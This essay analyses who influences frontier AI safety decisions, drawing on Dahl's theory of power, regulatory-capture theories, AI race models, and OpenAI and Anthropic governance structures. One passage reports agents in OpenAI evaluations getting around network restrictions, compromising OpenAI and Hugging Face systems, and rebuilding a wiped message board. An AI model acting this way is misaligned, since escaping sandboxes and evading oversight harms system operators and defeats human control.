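# Influence of technology executives and elected officials over AI safety

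## Which decisions are at stake, and what counts as influence

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known in the industry as frontier models. The heads of those companies decide when to train such a model, how to test it and whether to release it to the public. Investors fund the work, legislators can pass laws about it, and regulators enforce whatever laws exist. People disagree about which of these groups determines how safe the technology turns out to be. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a November 2025 interview with Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Amodei told Anderson Cooper of CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,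 Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one."

Cooper was asking about legitimacy, which is separate from the harder question of how much Amodei's wishes affect what happens. An unelected person can have far more influence than an elected one.

### The decisions and the people who make them

A safety decision is any choice that changes the risk from an AI system. These are the main ones in the United States.

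| Safety decision | Who normally makes it | Who else can push on it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new frontier model | The chief executive and research leaders | Investors and suppliers of computing power, who can withhold what training needs |
| Release it | The chief executive, with advice from the teams that test it | The board; rivals, whose launches raise the cost of waiting |
| Restrict who may use it, or for what | The company | Large customers, including the military; courts |
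| Disclose an incident | The company | Employees, victims, the press; a legislature that makes reporting compulsory |
| Pause training or use | The company | The board; an agency or court with the legal power to order it |
| Pass a law | Congress and the president, or a state legislature and governor | Companies, campaigners, voters |
| Enforce a law | Agencies and prosecutors | The president, who picks many of their heads; courts |

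Companies fill the middle column in the first five rows mostly by default. At the time of the interview, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to run safety tests. This left the companies largely to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

Officials have different tools. A US president can direct federal agencies, appoint their leaders, decide much of what the government buys, and veto bills. Congress can pass a statute that binds every company in the country, but both chambers have to agree on the text. It can also investigate. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman in September 2026 as part of a formal probe into an OpenAI security incident, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. A state legislature can regulate companies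 that do business in its state unless federal law displaces its rules (preemption). Rogelberg counts 38 states with transparency or safety measures of some kind. An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, though these can be broad. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, opened an industry-wide probe into AI harms in 2026 without a new AI law.

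Other people also influence AI safety at particular moments. Courts can strike down a rule or award damages. Employees can refuse, resign or talk to reporters. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can publish a warning.

### The counterfactual test

Influence, as the word is used from here on, means the degree to which a decision would have been different had the actor wanted something else. The idea goes back to the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl. In 1957 Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, treated one person's power over another as the ability to get the other to do what he would not otherwise do, and then turned that into arithmetic. Let p1 be the probability of some response if the actor does something, and p2 the probability if the actor does not. The amount of power is

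M = p1 − p2

Suppose the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance if he stays silent. The president's power over this decision, M, is the difference, 0.3. If the two probabilities were equal, he would have no power over it, however good his speech. M is negative when a request makes the outcome less likely, as with a son who reliably goes swimming when his father asks him to mow the lawn.

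Dahl also offered a variant, M*, which compares what happens when a senator works *for* a bill with what happens when the same senator works *against* it. M* is closer to the definition above because it measures the effect of a senator changing their mind, not just staying silent.

The table applies the variant to a release date. The case and its numbers are invented. A company plans to launch a model on 1 June. The head of safety testing asks for three more weeks, a senator publishes a letter asking for the same thing, the chief executive agrees, and the model comes out on 22 June. Each row shows the result of changing what one person wants and letting everyone else react.

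| Actor | Chance of the delay, given what the actor wanted | Chance had the actor wanted 1 June | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Head of safety testing | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Senator | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

All three got the date they asked for. The senator could truthfully tell voters that the company delayed after the letter, even though the letter had almost no effect. The last column adds up to more than 1 because the same effect can count toward more than one actor's score. The head of testing worked through the chief executive, so both score high for the same three weeks. A rival company could also score high without contacting anyone, if changing its own launch plan would have changed the chief executive's mind.

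The test has a known weakness. Suppose the board would also have refused to launch on 1 June. Then the outcome would have been the same even if the chief executive alone had decided differently, so the chief executive's score drops to about zero, even though the chief executive made the decision. When two parties would each have stopped something, the test has to be applied to both together.

The bigger problem is that nobody can observe how June would have gone under different conditions. Dahl had the same problem with much better data. He and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by their influence over Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the vote itself as a stand-in. As a result, a senator who guessed which side would win and joined it, whom Dahl called a chameleon, would rank at the top without influencing anyone.

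Frontier releases are far rarer than Senate votes, so researchers mostly fall back on process tracing, reconstructing one decision step by step to see whose intervention changed it. Dahl's two preconditions for influence help here, since the actor must act before the other person responds, and the two must have some connection. Many claims of influence fail one of these conditions and can be rejected without estimating a probability.

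Dahl also warned against ranking people by overall power. He could make ten students sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could keep about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought no one could say which of them had more power, because no single scale combines how many people respond, what they do and how much the odds of their doing it change. For the same reason, no one can say whether Altman is more powerful than the Senate majority leader without specifying a decision.

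### Things that look like influence

Formal authority is the right, under a law, charter or contract, to make or block a decision. A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop it. Both are easy to look up, which makes them tempting substitutes for influence. Dahl imagined a company president whose every new policy wins instant obedience, until someone notices that the head of sales had proposed each one to him first. (How company boards use their authority depends on share structures and charters.)

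Access means meeting with the people who make a decision. On 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted the leaders of the frontier companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary agreement on self-regulation, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Earlier that month several of them had called for slower development, and Trump had rejected the idea. But Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that the Accord gave the companies federal approval for regular meetings on safety standards, which they had said antitrust law put at risk. Their access may have led to that approval, or the administration may have wanted to give it anyway. Their attendance alone doesn't show which.

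Agenda-setting works earlier, by shaping which questions come up at all. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, complained that researchers studied only visible decisions and so missed "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues. If a senator never drafts a licensing bill because it would die in committee, there is no vote to study. They also described how visible decisions can make someone look more powerful than they are. If a president sends Congress only bills it already likes, they will all pass, but that record is no evidence of power over Congress. A later critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), argues that the concept conflates covert control by particular people with a general bias in the system, and that it is of little use in empirical work. The objection is strong, because when nothing happens, many different people could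 be responsible.

Bachrach and Baratz used "power" more narrowly than Dahl, to mean compliance that comes from fear of a penalty. If the penalty has to be imposed, they called it force, because the threat has failed. By that standard, some dramatic government actions show less power than they seem to. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from dealing with it. Amodei, in CBS News' *Full interview*, called the move "retaliatory and punitive" and defended the limits his company had wanted on the government's use of its models. Hegseth could hurt Anthropic, but at that point he had not made it comply. The penalty may still have influenced other companies that were watching.

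The political theorist Steven Lukes went further, arguing in passages quoted in *Lukes on power* (2010) that power is most effective when it prevents conflict from arising, because the losers do not see that their interests are at stake. If the public came to believe that any safety rule hands victory to China, no one would need to lobby against safety rules. Lukes held that claims about people's real interests must rest on hypotheses that evidence can refute. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss any opinion they dislike as the product of somebody's power.

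The last form of influence is structural power, which a business has without lobbying because officials depend on its investment, products or knowledge. Political scientists have built formal models of it. An official may drop a rule because a company would dislike it, even before the company says anything, so influence should be defined by what an actor wants rather than by what the actor does.

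### Why getting what you want proves little

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips most of the AI industry uses, argued that no company should ask the government for more AI regulation. The same month, Trump rejected calls to limit the technology, and in a call with Huang at a conference he suggested that he was unwilling to intervene. Huang may have influenced Trump, but The New York Times also reports that Trump frames AI as a race with China that America must win, and he might have taken the same position if Huang had never spoken to him. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all backed a slower pace and did not get it. Because executives were on both sides of the question, any policy would have matched the wishes of some of them.

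Scholars of regulation call this problem capture, meaning that regulation shifts from serving the public interest to serving the regulated industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that observers diagnose it far too readily. Their favourite example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new railroad regulator, because such a commission would adopt the railroads' view as it aged. The letter shows only that Olney expected capture, though scholars have cited it ever since as proof that capture happened.

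Carpenter and Moss (2013) argue that anyone who alleges capture must define the public interest in falsifiable terms, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. According to the summary of their work in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, few studies have shown more than a correlation between industry wishes and official decisions. Ordinary representation could produce that correlation, as could an overlap between what the industry wants and what is good for the public.

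The first requirement is the difficult one for AI, because people disagree about what the public interest requires. Engstrom (2013) notes that any argument about capture depends on a difficult counterfactual about what the public interest would have required. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people who want "regulatory capture" of scaring legislators into regulating open-source models out of existence. Somebody who thinks runaway AI is the main danger could also allege capture when a government declines to regulate.

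Someone can also influence a decision without influencing the safety outcome, meaning whether harm follows. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) relays a UN panel's account of what happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026. AI agents in the company's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, a decision it made itself, but this hardly changed the outcome. Once evaluations restarted, the agents built another board within days.

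### Three claims about who is in control

Some hold that executives make the decisions. Amodei's answer to Cooper suggests this, and Austin argues that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions in private because Congress has not acted. She cites a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate testing and incident reports. They have modelled it on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, but it has no equivalent of the federal agency that oversees the stockbrokers' body.

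A second view is that governments hold the decisive power and seldom use it. Trump threatened the frontier companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down, and the FTC chairman disclosed his probe the morning after the Accord. A government that can prosecute a company, or cut it off from military contractors, seems able to influence what the company does. Dahl would call these abilities *bases* of power, which are inert until someone uses them. But companies may also adjust to a threat that is never carried out, so disuse alone does not show weakness.

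The third claim is that competition leaves nobody in control. Rosenbacke and colleagues make this case most fully in a preprint of October 2026, arguing that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different groups, with nothing connecting them. Companies build and decide, while evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. Investors could factor risk into their valuations but more often reward speed, and governments can regulate only inside their own borders. Because no company can slow the others, each goes faster than it thinks wise. Financial commitments add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months.

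They want every developer, funder and regulator to answer three questions in public: who inside the organisation can say no; who outside it checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A proper answer needs a named person, a date, a number, and a way to stop that somebody has used or tested. They also want records of the decisions before a release as well as the release itself, because it is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, and the earlier ones may have made it inevitable. In the hypothetical June case, the real choice might therefore have come months before anyone argued about a date.

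The paper argues for a position but doesn't test it. Its fifty historical precedents, from the football referee to quarantine, are illustrations, and the authors concede that none of the theory they draw on shows that their proposals would work. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The paper's weakest evidence is for the claim that no company can slow down alone. Much of it consists of statements by executives, who have good reason to say this if they would rather not slow down.

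Much of the disagreement between the three camps comes from not specifying what Dahl called scope, meaning the decisions over which someone has influence. A chief executive can have nearly complete influence over one model's release date but almost none over the pace of the whole industry, which a president might be able to change without intervening in any release date. The camps' claims conflict only over whether a company whose leader wanted to wait would have waited while its rivals pressed ahead and the government was free to step in.

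## Theories and models of business power over government

A company's freedom to wait depends partly on whether the government would make its rivals wait too. Economists and political scientists have argued for half a century about when governments act against business. Four of their theories are relevant to AI and make different predictions.

### Why business wins, and when it should lose

The economist George Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a good with buyers and sellers. The state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, so its power is valuable to any industry that can use it against competitors. Politicians, in turn, need votes and money. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and mainly serves that industry. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory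 capture" in the article, although it is now widely associated with him.

The public rarely outbids the industry, for a reason Stigler took from Mancur Olson's work on collective action (ProMarket, 2021). In a hypothetical case where a rule moves $100 million a year from ten million consumers to five companies, each company gains $20 million, while each consumer loses $10, which is too little to justify hiring a lobbyist.

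For AI, the theory predicts that the safety rules that pass will cost the largest developers less, relative to their size, than other developers. A law that burdens only the largest developers and passes despite their united opposition would count against the theory. A law that burdens smaller developers more would be weaker evidence for it than it looks. Drug-safety testing costs small innovators more than established firms, and the American bank reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of the market, but both sets of rules may still have made people safer. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a less absolute version of the theory by Sam Peltzman, who built on Stigler's work. Another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of Stigler's article.

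In 1977, Charles Lindblom described the classic form of structural power, in which business can influence government without lobbyists. Private companies decide where to build and whom to hire, and voters blame the government when jobs disappear. Governments can forbid companies to do something but can't easily order them to invest, so officials have to offer inducements. Lindblom called the result the privileged position of business. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees it in the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory.

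If Lindblom was right, two governments that face equal lobbying should still write different rules, with weaker ones where growth depends more on AI investment. Companies' threats to leave should work only where leaving is realistic. These predictions are hard to test because an official who drops a rule for fear of losing a data centre leaves the same written record as one who thinks the rule is silly. Critics also objected that Lindblom treated a small group of top executives as if they were business as a whole. When AI companies disagree about a rule, it isn't obvious which way the fear of losing investment should push officials.

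In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that business has more power over policy when the public pays less attention. He studied conflicts over corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan. Managers tended to get their way when few voters were watching, because legislators and journalists deferred to their expertise and informal committees did much of the rule-making. Once voters cared, politicians had a reason to defy the managers. If the same holds for AI, companies will have more influence over technical standards and late amendments than over widely reported disputes, and their advantage will shrink after a well-publicised incident. But such an incident would also teach officials about the risk, so a tougher law afterwards could result from what they learned as much as from public attention.

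The remaining account starts from conflict between businesses. Gary Becker argued in 1983 that a group can gain political influence by spending time and money, as can its opponents. If an industry splits, the result should depend on the balance between the coalitions. Safety bills that part of the AI industry supports should therefore pass more often than otherwise similar bills that the whole industry opposes. The AI industry is already split in this way, with companies funding rival political groups.

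The coalitions can include industries other than the one being regulated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator might end up serving industries that AI threatens, such as education, healthcare, finance, law and the media. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Richard Epstein argues that interest-group politics thrives in regulation generally, but that the regulated industry often comes second.

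### A trial run in California

California's consumer privacy law of 2018 shows several of these mechanisms at once. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) presents it as a warning about capture. Legislators feared that voters would approve a privacy ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer. To prevent that, they rushed through their own bill, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Industry groups tried to shape the bill rather than block it. Its broad definition of personal information threatened many smaller advertising firms, while the dominant platforms could argue that their practices fell outside it and could more easily absorb the compliance costs.

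Companies then tried to influence the new agency that would enforce the law. They commented on draft rules, funded white papers and hired former officials to run their compliance divisions.

Dickinson draws mainly on Stigler, whose theory fits the distribution of costs, but Culpepper's fits the timing better. While the industry faced a public vote, it got a law it probably would not have chosen, and its gains came in the drafting and the rule-making. The counterfactual test adds a point that Dickinson leaves out, which is that the developer may have had more influence than Google over whether California legislated, since there would probably have been no law in 2018 if he had not wanted one. The companies' influence was over what the law required.

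Dickinson concedes that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights, and he does not claim that the voters' version would have been better policy. His diagnosis falls short of the standard Carpenter and Moss set because he never establishes what the public interest required.

### The regulator who learns too late

Stigler described industries that already had political power, but new industries have to acquire it. In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Callander (2025) asks whether policymakers will still be able to regulate AI by the time they learn what harm it does.

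1. The policymaker wants to serve the public but does not yet know which rules would do so.
2. Laboratory tests reveal only some harms. She learns about the rest as people use the technology, so faster growth means faster learning.
3. Growth also brings political power. Elected officials want votes, and an industry can deliver them through the people it employs, a sympathetic message, money, and a presence in the right districts.
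4. The industry uses this power to stop rules it dislikes.

Her control over policy therefore shrinks as she learns more. If she learns enough in time, she can fix the rules, but otherwise she knows what to do and lacks the votes. Callander's cautionary example is the crypto industry, which used the market value of its largest firms to make the biggest political contributions of the 2024 US elections.

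He makes the argument without equations, and an invented example shows which assumptions it depends on. An industry has size 1 today and doubles every year. The policymaker recognises the harm once the industry reaches size 8. Each unit of size gives the industry 2 units of political power, and it can block her once it has more than 10. The rows below change one assumption at a time.

| Version (all numbers invented) | Year she recognises the harm | Industry's power that year | Can she still regulate? |
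|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 16 | No |
| The industry doubles every two years instead | 6 | 16 | No |
| Better testing reveals the harm at size 4 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Each unit of size brings only 1 unit of power | 3 | 8 | Yes |
| A protected agency raises the blocking threshold to 20 | 3 | 16 | Yes |

Slower growth doesn't help. It gives her three more years, but she learns at half the speed and faces an equally powerful industry at the end. This follows from assuming that her learning and the industry's power both depend only on the industry's size. A pause would help if she used the time to learn in another way, such as by testing models before release.

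Callander proposes two ways to weaken the link between size and power. Congress could give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry is strong. The agency would have some protection because opponents in the Senate would need a supermajority to change its mandate, though he admits that the industry might capture the agency instead. Alternatively, regulators could keep the sources of political power in separate firms, so that the companies with the most money are not also the ones with many jobs and a popular message. Competing AI firms might then lobby against each other and reveal what they know about the technology in the process.

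The weakest step in the argument is from the industry's size to its power. Callander says the two do not rise in proportion, and one source of power he identifies, a sympathetic message, could weaken as the industry grows. If the harm is visible enough for the policymaker to notice, voters may notice it too. Under Culpepper's theory, the industry would then lose its advantage just when Callander expects it to be too strong.

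### What a race leaves an executive free to do

None of this explains why a company would want to move faster than its own leaders think safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written by three researchers then associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small model of that problem. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

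A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is ε/n, because identical teams each win with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

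s = μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and s = 1 otherwise

Safety falls as competing teams become more numerous or more hostile to each other. It rises as skill plays a larger part in deciding the race, because a team then gains less from skimping on safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0% |
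| 5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |

In the five-team race with enmity at 1, a chief executive who insists on complete safety while the other four stay at a safety level of 0.2 reduces her company's chance of winning from 20% to less than 0.01%. The chance of disaster remains at almost exactly 80%, so she has practically no influence over the safety outcome even though she has full authority over her own company's precautions. If all five executives chose complete safety, the risk would be zero. With two teams, she would have a little more influence. Her choice would lower the chance of disaster from 50% to about 44%, and her chance of winning would drop from 50% to 12.5%.

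An executive in this model can choose to slow down, but usually has to give up winning to do so unless the company has a lead. When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and Armstrong and colleagues find that its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, and the level falls toward zero as the lead shrinks. A company that says it can pause only if it is well ahead is making much the same argument.

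Extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is a reason not to publish capability scores, although secrecy also makes it harder to build trust, according to the paper.

The model makes slowing down look more futile than it may be, because it leaves out most of what could reward caution. In the model, a careful executive cannot win customers with a safer product, shame rivals into copying her, or ask Congress to restrict them. It also assumes that nobody can change course later and that the winner takes everything. The model therefore identifies conditions under which executives would be right to say that competition leaves them no choice, but it does not show that they are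 right.

A law could change those conditions by making every company take the same precautions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator who sets minimum safety standards for the creators of general-purpose AI and for the specialists who adapt it to particular uses. A weak standard for the specialists alone can backfire. Suitable standards for both groups act as a commitment device. They lead to more safety and better performance than no regulation, and can leave every regulated company better off. An executive who asks for regulation could therefore be sincere. But the model assumes that the regulator can choose the right standards and enforce them, an assumption Stigler attacked.

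The two literatures also differ on how many companies there should be. In most versions of the race, fewer teams are safer, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that a concentrated market raises the financial stakes for each company and could increase lobbying and regulatory capture. Callander likewise favors vigorous competition, so that the industry can't present a united position. A merger between two frontier developers might reduce the pressure to cut corners but create a company that no legislature could control.

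### Does regulation invite capture?

Dickinson's answer is to legislate less. He argues that courts can already apply the law of fraud, contract and negligence to AI case by case, without predicting how the technology will develop. New rules require knowledge that officials lack. Agencies struggle to hire specialists, and even good specialists don't know how companies use and adjust their systems in practice. So officials ask the companies, which recommend their own internal procedures as best practice, knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to comply.

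Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) is more sympathetic to safety rules but shares the worry. Its abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, calls AI safety a field with "enormous potential" for capture. Metcalf argues for caution and examines several proposals for reducing the danger. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in the old image of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists campaigned for Sunday bans on alcohol out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from the bans. On this view, the advocates' sincerity does not prevent capture, because it makes rules that others profit from look respectable.

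Captured rules might do more harm than having none. *Both eyes open* (2023) describes them as a possible smokescreen that discourages decision makers from acting when action matters most. It proposes a market of many private regulators, because even a powerful company would find it hard to collude with most of them, but it does not claim to have solved the problem.

But capture can be an argument for regulating early. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* treats it as a reason to consider rules before harm occurs, and Callander wants to assign authority while the industry is still weak. Dickinson thinks officials know least and depend most on company experts during that same early period. Both could be right, since the industry can have a monopoly on knowledge before it has much political power. The models can't settle the dispute over whether that monopoly or later political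 power does more damage to a law.

Dickinson's choice of baseline is also flawed. He ends his discussion of capture with a choice between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be," but the two may differ little if Google is happy with the status quo. The paper on private governance, which also opposes a central regulator, notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulatory structures without seeking new ones. Wealthy companies can also afford long lawsuits, so leaving matters to the courts does not remove their advantages.

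*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes this reply furthest, counting delayed, diluted and unenforced rules as capture. Policy experts interviewed about American AI policy worried mainly about weak or missing regulation. Birhane and colleagues sorted the methods of capture into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common justifications included appeals to the national interest and the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

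The count shows how often these tactics appear in the selected articles, not how often they worked. According to the paper, measuring the extent of capture was not an aim. The categories are also very broad. They include attempts to influence new rules, but also contentious readings of copyright and labour law, and a company can break a law without having influenced anyone who wrote it.

The requirements that Carpenter and Moss set apply both to claims that a new safety law proves capture and to claims that the lack of one does, because a term that fits either outcome explains nothing. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, observed that challengers as well as the biggest companies were asking governments to intervene, which counts against the view that safety rules are always a ploy by incumbents.

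### The numbers nobody has

Neither Callander nor Armstrong and colleagues estimated anything from data. In the two-team race, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero, but nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody knows how much political power a billion dollars of AI revenue brings either, or whether the amount is the same in Texas and California. The models can show that an executive would be nearly powerless under certain conditions, but not that Sam Altman is, or how much influence he has over any particular decision.

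A related problem is that a single event often fits several of the four accounts. Suppose a state senator withdraws an AI licensing bill. Companies may have lobbied her, or she may have feared losing a planned data centre. Voters may not have been paying attention, so that she had nothing to gain from a fight. She may also have decided that it was a bad bill. Researchers need process tracing to tell these explanations apart.

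## Charters, shares and boards inside AI companies

Tracing a decision starts with finding out who had the right to make it, and companies must document much of that. In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, the directors hire and fire the chief executive, and the chief executive decides what to sell. The leading AI companies have changed different parts of this structure to protect a founder or a mission. OpenAI rewrote its rules in 2025, and Anthropic did so in 2026.

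### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan, and OpenAI dropped it. Under the deal Fortune (2025) described that October, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

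OpenAI's foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, these shares give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The removal power is not described as sole, so someone else could also hold one. The foundation must also approve any sale of the company, any change to its mission and, with some exceptions, any new shares that vote on directors. These powers don't depend on the size of the foundation's stake, which was about 26% at the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft's. The foundation keeps control as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up.

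OpenAI's foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their successors. The undertakings required at least two foundation directors to be off the company's board by late October 2026. The others can sit on both boards, so the people who oversee the company's directors may largely be those same directors. OpenAI agreed to give directors who serve on both boards annual training on the duties of each role.

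The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, which only requires directors to balance the two. But the memorandum contains no test for deciding which questions count as safety or security matters, and some decisions, such as when to launch a model, affect both risk and revenue.

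The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control. Officials can be expected to credit themselves in a press release, but the evidence of government influence is stronger here than in most cases. The two offices intervened before OpenAI changed its plan, they could have sued to stop it, and the new plan was closer to what they wanted. Others, including former employees and Elon Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, were pushing in the same direction, so the states' share of the credit is uncertain.

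OpenAI could offer California benefits in return. Six of the nine recitals that open the state's memorandum with the company describe these, including thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic impact, and OpenAI's first undertaking is to keep its headquarters there. Lindblom's theory of structural power would predict this emphasis, but the recitals can't show that the attorney general would have demanded more from a company with fewer employees.

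California mostly gained information from the memorandum. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move out of state. The attorney general can hire experts to review any of these changes at OpenAI's expense. The memorandum doesn't let him veto them, but he can go to court in San Francisco if he thinks OpenAI has broken it.

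### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI in 2020, set it up as a for-profit public benefit corporation and later added an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are insulated from any financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out the original design, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the trustees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, joined it.

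Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the stock into five classes, only one of which is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, other ordinary shareholders | General matters, one vote per share |
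| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |

The Class F share gives Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on shareholder proposals and on the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each of the seven gets one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them can control it. It also reports that each will keep ordinary shares worth 1.6% of the total vote after the offering. If all seven vote the same way, they will have about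 61% of the vote.

The Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected to fire him, or replace them with others who would. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety rules, the trustees also couldn't veto releases. They received the company's reasoning before a launch, but the chief executive and a designated officer made the decision.

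In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so a dispute between the founders and the trustees would depend on how employees voted. The original design had a similar failsafe, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

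Because the independent Trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and may skip some of the exchange's governance requirements. It is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, who is Dario's sister, on the committee that handles director nominations, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

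These arrangements are meant to be temporary. The Class F share disappears once most of the founders have gone, and Class E disappears at the same time. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which slow any attempt by outsiders to take over a board.

### Founder and parent control

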